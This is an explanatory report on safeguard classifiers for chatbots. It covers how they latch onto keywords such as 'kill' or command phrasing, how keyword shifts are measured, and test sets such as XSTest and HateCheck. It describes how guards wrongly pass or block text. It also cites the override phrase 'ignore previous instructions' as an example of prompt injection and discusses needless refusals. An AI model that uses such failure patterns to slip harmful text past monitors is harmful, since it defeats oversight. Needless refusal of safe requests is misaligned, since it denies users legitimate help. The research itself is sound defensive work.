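# Measuring how safeguard models cope with keyword shifts, and whether one out-of-distribution score is enough

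## Safeguard models, keyword shifts and what a score would have to do

A safeguard model, also called a guard model or moderation classifier, is a classifier that labels text as safe or harmful. Firms that run chatbots use one alongside the language model that answers users, to block, for example, a request for bomb-making instructions or an answer that contains them. Most safeguard models are themselves language models that developers have trained further on examples labeled safe or harmful.

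Many safeguard models rely on words that were associated with one label in their training examples, and they make errors when those words appear with the other label. A common test for this weakness is to run a model on data from a new source and report a single score. How informative that score is depends on how the new data differs from the training data and which errors the score counts.

### From text to verdict

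Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early safeguard model built on a large language model. It receives a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and a required output format (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the violated categories.

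Behind the word lies a number. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turn the logits of the two possible answers into a probability. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", then

p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

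A text with u = 2 and s = 1 gets a score of 0.73. The guard labels a text "harmful" if its score reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. At a threshold of 0.5, a common default, the guard blocks this text, but at 0.8 it lets the text through. The errors users see therefore depend on both the model and the operator's choice of threshold.

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) distinguish guard checks on the user's prompt from checks on the language model's output, which can cover the whole response or run token by token as it is generated. When a guard rejects an answer, the user typically gets a fixed refusal instead, and *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) treats the language model and guard as one system on that basis. Researchers, including Abdelnasser and colleagues, also use guards to grade other models' safety,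 and a guard's mistake about a word then carries over into another model's benchmark result.

Safeguard models differ in size and in the labels they use. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a model with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with others of 7 to 27 billion. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". Operators can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

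### Two pairs of prompts

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program, but it shares most of its words with "How do I kill a person?" A guard trained on examples in which "kill" appeared mainly in harmful prompts may flag both. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a test suite for chat models based on such contrasts, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. They attributed the needless refusals they found to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words or phrases.

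Innocuous words can cause the same trouble. The question "How do I write a cover letter?" and the command "Write a cover letter for me" are equally safe. But in the training data of WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful prompts tend to be commands, so a guard trained on it can learn to treat the command form itself as a sign of harm.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) raised this problem for safeguard models in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*. It had already appeared in classifiers of toxic online comments, and researchers had built HateCheck, a suite of hand-written tests for hate-speech detectors, to probe such failures.

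A keyword is a word that correlates with one label in a model's training data. It may be a topic word such as "kill" or a style word such as "how" or "write". A keyword shift is a change between training and test data in how often keywords occur or which label they correlate with.

Developers know about the danger, and some act on it. Qwen paired unsafe training prompts with safe ones of the same shape, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that "make" would not become a sign of harm. That pair doesn't keep "bomb" from becoming one. In the same data recipe, Qwen had its generator put "bomb", "TNT" and "C4" into prompts about explosives, which probably ties those words more tightly to the unsafe label.

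### Shortcuts, and data from inside and outside the distribution

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a text safe or harmful. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

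New pictures with the old layout are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same source as the training data. The rearranged pictures are out-of-distribution (OOD) data because they come from a different source. Both terms are relative to a model. For example, WildGuard's test set is ID for WildGuard but OOD for NemoGuard, a safeguard model that NVIDIA trained on a different dataset.

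No ID test could have exposed the star-and-moon network's shortcut, because a rule based on position and one based on shape give the same answers on ID data. Shortcuts remain a problem with newer methods. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) report in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that discriminative classifiers, which learn only what separates the labels, often pick up shortcuts that fail under minor shifts.

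"Kill" is arguably a good clue, since people who want to kill someone do tend to use the word. Bell and Wang (2026) give this view some support in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. They found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the statistical definition of a spurious correlation (one that is not causal). Instead, researchers reject a correlation if it is irrelevant to the task, if it fails on new data, if a human would not use it, or if it does social harm. "Write" is irrelevant to the task, but "kill" is harder to dismiss, and a careful human reader would give it some weight too. Relying on "kill" alone still counts as a shortcut here because the harm in a request depends on what the person wants to kill.

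### Two kinds of shift

Keywords can become more or less common, or they can change which label they go with. The names frequency shift and association shift will do for these. Take 10,000 prompts and the word "kill", with invented numbers:

| | Prompts with "kill" | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| After a frequency shift | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| After an association shift | 200 | 60 | 140 |

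A guard that flags every prompt with "kill" wrongly blocks 20 safe prompts on data like its training set. After the frequency shift it wrongly blocks 100, but it is still right about nine in ten of the prompts it flags. After the association shift it wrongly blocks 140 and is wrong about seven in ten of the prompts it flags. The frequency shift only increases the number of errors the rule was already making, whereas the association shift makes "kill" an unreliable sign that a prompt is unsafe.

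Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the mechanism explicit. They treat an input x as core content, which fixes the label, plus attributes such as a background or, in this case, a keyword a. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The keyword affects the prediction through the middle factor. If the word is equally likely under either label once the core content is given, that factor equals 1 and has no effect. If the word is more likely under the harmful label in the training data, given the same core content, the factor rises above 1 and raises the probability of "harmful" for every text that contains the word, whatever the request is. Yang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and distinguish it from attribute imbalance, where some attributes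 are rare in training.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, draw a similar line between diversity shift and correlation shift, though it does not fall in quite the same place. Their diversity shift covers only features that are entirely absent from either the training or the test data. Their correlation shift covers features that occur in both but change their link with the label. For each value z of such a feature, with p for the training data and q for the test data, they take

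½ × √(p(z) · q(z)) × Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

where the sum runs over the labels, and then add up over all values. A word that becomes five times as common with the same odds of harm contributes nothing to either measure. The association shift in the table contributes ½ × 0.02 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.012 through the prompts with "kill", on a scale that ends at 1, although it multiplied the wrongly blocked prompts by seven. A shift can be tiny as a property of the data and still ruin a guard's verdicts on the people it touches.

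Ye and colleagues compared 15 OOD generalisation methods against plain training on image datasets, and most beat it on at most one of the two kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on images, text and medical data and also found gains on only some kinds of shift. An OOD score that mixes the kinds can therefore make a guard look robust to one kind of shift when it is only robust to another.

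### Four cells

The true label and the presence or absence of a harm-associated keyword together define four groups, or cells. Yang and colleagues form their subpopulations the same way, from attributes and labels.

| | Harm-associated keyword present | Harm-associated keyword absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How do I kill a person?" (congruent) | "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?" (conflicting) |
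| Safe | "How do I kill a Python process?" (conflicting) | "How do I boil an egg?" (congruent) |

Keywords point to the true label in a congruent example and to the wrong label in a conflicting one. A guard that only looked for keywords would get every congruent example right and every conflicting example wrong. A frequency shift moves texts from one column to the other, and an association shift moves them between congruent and conflicting cells.

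Conflicting cells are often small, so errors in them barely change average accuracy. CivilComments, a standard set of online comments for training toxicity classifiers, is divided into groups by label and by the identities a comment mentions. Yang and colleagues report that the largest group makes up 21.1% of the training data and the smallest 0.7%. On test data with the same mix, a classifier could get every comment in the smallest group wrong and lose only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

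### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard reads 400 prompts at a fixed threshold:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Suppose a guard flags 80 of 100 harmful texts and 30 of 300 safe ones. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, which is 80 of 110, or 73%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 76%.

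Computing AUC requires results at every threshold, and a single table covers only one. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every harmful text scores above every safe one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, uses a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

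### What a single score would have to do

A single number for how well a guard copes with keyword shifts would have to meet four requirements:

1. Tracking: it worsens when the model's reliance on keywords grows.
2. Isolation: it does not move for unrelated reasons.
3. Direction: it shows whether the errors are missed harm or blocked safe text.
4. Comparability: it compares fairly models with different training data.

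ID accuracy does not track reliance on keywords, for the reason the stars and moons illustrate. OOD accuracy can also fail to track it. If the new data consist mostly of congruent examples, a guard that relies only on keywords scores well, and greater reliance may even raise the score.

The effect of a keyword shift is hard to isolate because datasets differ in many ways at once. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, a simple classifier using a language model's internal features could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Any of the differences it picked up might lower a safeguard model's score on new data.

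Scores also depend on how harm is defined. Ding and colleagues graded texts on five levels of severity, then drew the line between safe and unsafe at three different places. On the same prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 19.2% between the strictest line and the loosest, even with a threshold tuned for each. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller share of texts counted as harmful. Benign texts make up half of the benchmark and the other four levels share the rest equally, so the harmful share falls from a half to a quarter as the line loosens. The guard in the table above, with its recall of 80% and false positive rate of 10%, would have an F1 of 84% if half the texts were harmful and 76% if a quarter were.

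F1 doesn't show whether a guard tends to miss harmful prompts or flag safe ones. A guard that caught 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 54 of the 300 safe ones would also have an F1 of 76%, but it would miss a quarter as many harmful prompts as the guard in the table and wrongly flag almost twice as many safe ones. Testing on only safe or only harmful prompts is no better. Röttger and colleagues added their unsafe prompts because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

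Guards are hard to compare partly because they learn from different lists of harms, as Inan and colleagues noted. Llama Guard has a category for guns and illegal weapons, but Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, does not. Scoring conventions also affect comparisons. Qwen reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its 8-billion-parameter guard on seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for a competitor, PolyGuard. That average uses whichever of strict and loose mode scored higher on each benchmark. If either mode is used throughout, the guard averages about 86, below PolyGuard.

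Keywords add another difficulty because they vary with the training set. A safe command is a conflicting example only for a guard whose training data tied commands to harm. A test full of safe commands will therefore favour a guard whose data had no such pattern, even if that guard depends just as heavily on other words.

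## Finding the keywords and measuring how far they have shifted

To measure a keyword shift, a tester first needs a list of the words associated with each label in the guard's training data. The score most often used to find these words ranks common words highest. For WildGuard, it picks out words that signal a question or a command more often than words about dangerous topics.

### Scoring words by local mutual information

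Tasawong and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), which measures how strongly and how often a word w goes with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had earlier applied the score to biased datasets in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, taking it from Stefan Evert's 2005 work on word co-occurrence. All three probabilities are calculated from word counts. p(w, y) is the number of times the word occurs under the label, divided by the number of words in the whole dataset. p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that fall under the label, and p(y) is the label's share of all words.

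Suppose the training prompts contain 100,000 words, split evenly between safe and harmful prompts, and "how" occurs 1,000 times, 900 of them in safe prompts. With natural logarithms, the LMI of "how" for the safe label is 0.009 × log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.0053. A word that occurs only 10 times, always in harmful prompts, is a more reliable sign of its label, but its LMI is 0.0001 × log(1 / 0.5), or about 0.00007, which is 1/76 of the score for "how".

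Common phrases can also get a high LMI in real data. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by their LMI with the label for refuted claims. "To be" ranked just above "unable to", although 50% of its occurrences were in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". *AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset built from people's real questions, similarly warns that "is a" and "there is" had a high LMI because they were common, not because they indicated the label.

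WildGuard's list fits this pattern. Tasawong and colleagues found that the five words most strongly associated with its safe label are "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". For the harmful label, their overview figure shows "Write", "Generate" and "Create" alongside "the", "to" and "a". It is reasonable to worry about these words, since a common word can affect many verdicts. But a tester interested in "kill" may not find it near the top of such a list.

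Dropping the first factor from LMI leaves the logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information (PMI), and this has the opposite fault. As Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out, a strict ranking by PMI puts words that occur only once at the top. They prefer a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. The table adds "kill", which occurs 200 times, to the invented example.

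| Word | Occurrences | Share under its label | PMI | LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how" | 1,000 | 90% safe | 0.59 | 0.0053 | 25.3 |
| "kill" | 200 | 90% harmful | 0.59 | 0.0011 | 11.3 |
| a rare word | 10 | 100% harmful | 0.69 | 0.00007 | 3.2 |

The z-statistic has a natural cut-off, whereas LMI only ranks words, so the tester must decide where to cut the list. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. After their correction for that many tests, a word needs a z of about 5, which "how" and "kill" would reach and the rare word would not. In a large dataset, though, very weak associations also pass. A word that occurs 20,000 times, with 52% of those occurrences under one label, has a z of 5.7. The two words with the highest z for SNLI's "neutral" label were "for" and "to".

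### Finding keywords without the training data

Developers of most guards against prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" in a model's input) have not released their training data. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, therefore compared public collections of ordinary prompts and attacks. They ranked the words in each collection by frequency and computed a rank difference for each word:

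Δr(w) = R_benign(w) − R_attack(w)

A word ranked 3,000th in ordinary prompts and 40th in attacks would get 2,960. Li and Liu then had a language model remove words it judged not especially typical of attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. That left 113 words, from which they built NotInject, a test set of harmless sentences.

Rank differences are a crude measure because a rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 60th to 10th, even if the larger rise reflects only a handful of occurrences. The filtering removes some of this noise, but it also removes words like "how" and "can", which no security expert would call typical of an attack. The remaining words are ones that people expect to mislead a guard, but a particular guard may not have learned them from its own data.

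Li and Liu also tested a trained guard directly by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. They treated each "attack" verdict as a sign of bias, because a single token cannot be an attack. The test requires no training data, but it can only find words that push the guard toward an "attack" verdict. If a guard passes the lone word "how", the verdict is correct, so the test cannot show that "how" would also help a harmful prompt get through. It also misses words that only have an effect in combination with others.

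Testing a model on single words can also show how much it has learned an association from its training data. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a classifier trained on SNLI and compared its outputs for words with high and low z-statistics. On average, the classifier gave "entailment" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. The gap was only 2.2 points for a classifier trained on RTE, another dataset of sentence pairs. A strong statistical link in the training data therefore does not reliably show how much a model uses a word.

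Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tried to close this gap by automating both the search for patterns and the check on the model:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label, and a second test on held-out data has to confirm each one.
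3. For each surviving pattern, the program looks at texts that contain it but have a different label. If the classifier doesn't predict the associated label unusually often there, the pattern is dropped.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the true label, and a second language model checks the rewrite. The pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than a set amount.

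On MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, the search produced ten patterns. The last step confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older language models that Ravuru and Srivastava had trained on the same data. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data but had no confirmed effect on either model. A list made from the training data alone would have been the same for both models.

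In film reviews, the search found sentiment words strongly associated with the labels, but the last step confirmed none of the 13 patterns that were common enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are what the task is about. The test's design may also have contributed. A rewrite that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive will usually add another positive word, so the prediction of a classifier that mostly counts positive words would hardly change. Similarly, a guard that relied on a whole family of violent words could pass the test whenever the rewrite of a harmful prompt replaced "kill" with "murder".

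UNMASK can only find patterns that someone could write as code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or tone. When several patterns occur in the same text, the rewrite usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK on BERT-type classifiers, not on guards built from large language models.

### Spurious words and fair evidence

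On the CivilComments data, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. UNMASK instead found patterns with words for six of the eight demographic identities that annotators had marked. Unlike an insult, the mention of a demographic group is not decent evidence that a comment is toxic, but the statistics alone do not separate the two kinds of word.

Gardner and colleagues would not try to separate them. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word should carry any information about the label, so that p(y | w) is the same for every label. By that standard, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually marks a positive review, but a competent reader can also understand reviews that negate the word or use it sarcastically. They grant that the word is useful to a developer who only wants to classify film reviews accurately.

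They also show how easily such correlations arise. Suppose "kill" would occur equally often in harmful and safe prompts, but whoever assembles the data discards each safe prompt containing it with probability r and draws a replacement. The harmful share of prompts with "kill" is then 1 / (2 − r), which is 67% when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share and only makes the correlation easier to detect.

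Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this standard rules out almost the entire vocabulary, since nearly every word correlates with some label in any realistic dataset. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It's also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein argued that identifying which correlations are likely to break requires knowledge of the task.

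A distinction from Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, is more useful for guards. They ask two questions about a word:

- **Necessity:** in a text that has both the word and the label, how likely is the true label to change if another fitting word takes its place?
- **Sufficiency:** in a text that has neither, how likely is the label to become true if someone puts the word in?

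"Write" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency for the harmful label. "Kill" is often necessary, since "How do I kill a person?" becomes harmless with most other verbs, but it isn't sufficient, because the question about killing a Python process is harmless.

How to test a model's reliance on a keyword depends on the kind of word. With "write", a tester can swap the word and require the same verdict. With "kill", a changed verdict is often correct, so the tester needs texts that all contain the word but have different labels. Other words in those texts then have to differ, and the model may make errors because of them. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this problem with classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another and tend to predict yes when the two share many words. On pairs with high overlap where the correct answer was no, RoBERTa scored 56.2% on a purpose-built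 test set and 93.6% on pairs from the ordinary evaluation data, so the shortcut's apparent severity depended on the test set. The purpose-built pairs also required grammar that was rare in training.

### Keyword ratios on six test sets

Tasawong and colleagues then used their word lists to compute keyword ratios, the percentage of a prompt's words that are on the list for a given label. They did this for WildGuard and NemoGuard, each with lists from its own training data, on six test sets. WildGuardTest mixes real and synthetic prompts, ORBench tests for needless refusals, OpenAIMod and ToxicChat contain prompts from real users, and XSTest and JailbreakBench contain crafted ones. Each cell below gives the average percentage of safe-associated words, then that of harm-associated words.

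| | WildGuard, safe prompts | WildGuard, harmful prompts | NemoGuard, safe prompts | NemoGuard, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training data | 33.0 / 16.5 | 9.6 / 34.4 | 28.8 / 14.5 | 24.8 / 23.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5 / 27.6 | 10.6 / 34.7 | 28.2 / 14.4 | 31.7 / 10.2 |
| ORBench | 14.6 / 29.8 | 18.4 / 28.3 | 26.1 / 15.8 | 22.9 / 22.4 |
| OpenAIMod | 7.3 / 26.3 | 7.4 / 24.7 | 28.0 / 8.0 | 25.3 / 10.2 |
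| ToxicChat | 10.7 / 23.8 | 8.5 / 30.5 | 27.1 / 9.3 | 29.4 / 11.9 |
| XSTest | 29.4 / 13.2 | 36.2 / 13.5 | 15.8 / 29.9 | 12.4 / 42.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 / 31.2 | 2.5 / 34.3 | 25.2 / 5.0 | 26.7 / 6.3 |

XSTest's safe prompts are similar to the safe prompts WildGuard was trained on, with 29.4% safe-associated words against 33.0%. They are less similar to NemoGuard's training data, with 15.8% against 28.8% by NemoGuard's lists. JailbreakBench's safe prompts, by contrast, are far from WildGuard's training data (3.7% against 33.0%) and close to NemoGuard's (25.2% against 28.8%). Ranking the two guards on either test set would therefore compare one guard near its training data with another further from it.

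Whether a shift counts as large depends on how much the training prompts vary. The standard deviation among NemoGuard's safe training prompts is 16.2 percentage points, and the average safe prompt in XSTest is only 0.8 standard deviations below their mean. For WildGuard's safe training prompts, the standard deviation is 13.1 points, and the average safe prompt in JailbreakBench is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean.

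A test set can also be close to the training data for one label and far from it for the other. Safe-associated words on WildGuard's list make up 36.2% of the words in XSTest's harmful prompts, compared with 9.6% in WildGuard's harmful training prompts. Tasawong and colleagues describe these XSTest prompts as commands, but such a high figure fits questions such as "How do I kill a person?" much better. XSTest's safe prompts therefore match WildGuard's keyword associations fairly well, while its harmful prompts strongly conflict with them. Safe-associated words are slightly more common in the harmful half than in the safe half, so the association has reversed. In OpenAIMod, these words are rare under both labels (7.3% and 7.4%), so they have become less frequent and no longer distinguish the labels.

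Keywords can shift even between training and test data from the same source. WildGuardTest is in-distribution for WildGuard, but its safe prompts contain about half as many safe-associated words as the safe training prompts and far more harm-associated words.

NemoGuard's lists need to be read more cautiously. Safe-associated words make up 28.8% of its safe training prompts and 24.8% of its harmful ones, so they barely separate the labels even in training. XSTest is full of questions and has a high share of harm-associated words, which suggests that question words are on NemoGuard's harmful list, the reverse of WildGuard's. For both guards, the ratio gives "the" as much weight as any other word on the list. It also describes only the prompts and doesn't show that a guard makes more errors on them.

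### When the training data are secret

Calculating keyword ratios requires word lists drawn from a guard's training data. Of the six guards that Tasawong and colleagues tested, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-3 had private training data, so nobody outside Google and Meta can compute the table above for them. Achara and Chhabra's *Watching the AI Watchdogs* examined four widely used closed-source moderation classifiers, including Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API. A tester can still run such a guard on a dataset that its developer probably did not use, but can only guess that the result is an out-of-distribution score, because the training data is unknown.

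Borrowing another guard's word list doesn't solve this, as the differences between WildGuard and NemoGuard show. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guards that judge a chatbot's replies depend on their training data in a similar way. These guards tend to treat signs of refusal as signs of safety, but two guards trained on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset or data derived from it were much less vulnerable. Feeding single tokens to a closed guard is still possible if its operator allows enough queries, but this method has the blind spots described above.

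### Shifts that an average hides

A tester could skip the word lists and measure how much the text as a whole has changed. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, compared this approach with narrower measures for toxicity classifiers. They measured overall change as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences in old and new text, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical. The narrower measures were the share of comments that attacked someone's identity and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier.

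Between earlier and later comments from CivilComments, the global distance was 0.0775, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30. But identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points and the rate of missed toxic comments rose by 1.23 points, and each increase set off its own alarm. Xin and colleagues also moved a classifier from one dataset of toxic comments to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The global distance was 0.2796, just below the threshold, but the rate of missed toxic comments rose by 13.1 points.

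Xin and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, and a global threshold of 0.25 would have caught the move to DynaHate. The rise in missed comments on CivilComments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it may reflect a larger share of toxic comments. They had set the classifier to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the older data if possible, and it still caught 84.5% of those in the newer data. On DynaHate the classifier did get worse, catching only 71%. The two cases do support the view that the size of a global shift is a poor guide to its kind, since one number covers changes in topic, spelling and who is under attack.

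Keyword ratios are narrower than a global distance, but they are also averages. Suppose there are 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful prompts of ten words each, and the number of safe prompts containing "kill" rises from 20 to 140, as in the earlier example of an association shift. The share of harm-associated words in safe prompts rises by only 0.24 percentage points. Using WildGuard's list, the standard deviations for harm-associated words in the safe test prompts range from about 8 to 13 points, so nobody would notice the change, even though wrongly blocked prompts increase sevenfold.

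## Building test sets that isolate keywords

The easiest way to see how a guard copes with new keywords is to run it on a dataset from another source, but much else usually changes too. Researchers have therefore built test sets in which less and less changes apart from the keywords. As these sets become more controlled, they get smaller and their texts look less like what users write.

### Holding out whole datasets

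A common in-distribution test is five-fold cross-validation. Developers split the pooled data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Almost every test example then closely resembles examples in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data by source instead. With K datasets, the tester trains K classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each on the dataset left out of its training.

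In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin applied this test to malicious prompts, meaning harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that shared a task, which left 17 rounds of testing. His main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, so the results apply to a simple probe and not a released guard. Its AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. With three other language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

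The Mosscap dataset shows how cross-validation can make a classifier look better than it is. Every prompt in it is a malicious attempt to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, and every prompt opens with the same instruction to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier that has seen some of these prompts in training can recognize the rest by that instruction alone.

Six of the datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in the training data:

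| Dataset | Rest of dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron contains only ordinary company emails. The four datasets other than Enron and Mosscap mix malicious and benign prompts. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's official test split has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps between the columns are approximate.

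Fomin argues that the pooled gap of 8.4 points understates the problem. Some of the largest datasets contain only everyday instructions, which the classifier gets right almost every time even when it has never seen the source (99.6% for one of them, Dolly). Their thousands of prompts shrink the pooled gap. On five datasets with a real mix of labels, the average gap was 12.5 points, though this is a gap in accuracy and the 8.4 is a gap in AUC, so the two are only loosely comparable. Pooling can also overstate the gap. The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.8 from another, which would lower the AUC even if each classifier ranked its own dataset well. The gaps for single datasets are easier to interpret.

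None of these gaps isolates keywords. Mosscap was the only source of password attacks, so leaving it out removed a vocabulary, an opening instruction and a whole type of attack at once. Holding out a dataset can also remove too little if a similar one stays in. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and when one was held out, the other stayed in the training data. Accuracy on the two together was 71.1% when they were held out one at a time, but it fell to 44.6% when Fomin left out both. How new a held-out dataset is therefore depends on what remains in the training data.

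Fomin also looked for shortcuts directly. He trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the leave-one-dataset-out gap, so treating that gap as a measure of keyword reliance goes beyond his claims.

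The method also requires retraining, so it evaluates a way of training a guard rather than a released guard. Retraining takes minutes with logistic regression but could be impractical for a guard with billions of parameters. For a released guard, the closest substitute is to test it on several datasets its developers did not train on.

### Contrast sets

A contrast set contains pairs of texts that differ by a small edit that changes the true label. The same people write both texts in a pair, which avoids differences between sources. Matt Gardner, Yoav Artzi and colleagues proposed such sets in 2020 for language tasks in general. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to hate-speech detection, with pairs such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants".

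The researchers drew on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate to list 59 abilities that a detector might need. They kept 29, each with its own test. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, and the other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful phrase to condemn it. They generated most of the 3,901 texts from templates. Five trained annotators labeled every text. If fewer than four agreed with a text's intended label, the researchers removed it and everything else from the same template, which left 3,728 texts.

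This structure can show that a model handles one family of keywords and fails on another. Perspective, the toxicity scorer, correctly classified 100% of hateful texts with profanity and 98.0% of harmless ones. With slurs, it correctly classified 66.0% of hateful texts and only 28.4% of harmless texts in which speakers reclaimed a slur for themselves. A single score for "offensive words" would have hidden this difference. Not all of these contrasts can be translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

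XSTest applies the same idea to prompts for chatbots. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, including:

- words with a second, harmless meaning ("a can of coke")
- figures of speech ("kill time")
- harmless targets ("gut a fish")
- harmless settings, such as a video game
- requests for definitions ("What is suicide?")
- private details of fictional characters

They then made the smallest edit that turned each safe prompt into an unsafe one. In the two types about discrimination and the two about privacy, each unsafe prompt contrasts with two safe ones, so there are 200 unsafe prompts instead of 250.

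Without a safety instruction, Mistral-7B fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but also only 23.5% of the unsafe ones, which shows why the unsafe half is needed. The pairs also test whether a model can tell safe and unsafe prompts apart when they share a word, such as "kill" in the questions about a Python process and a person.

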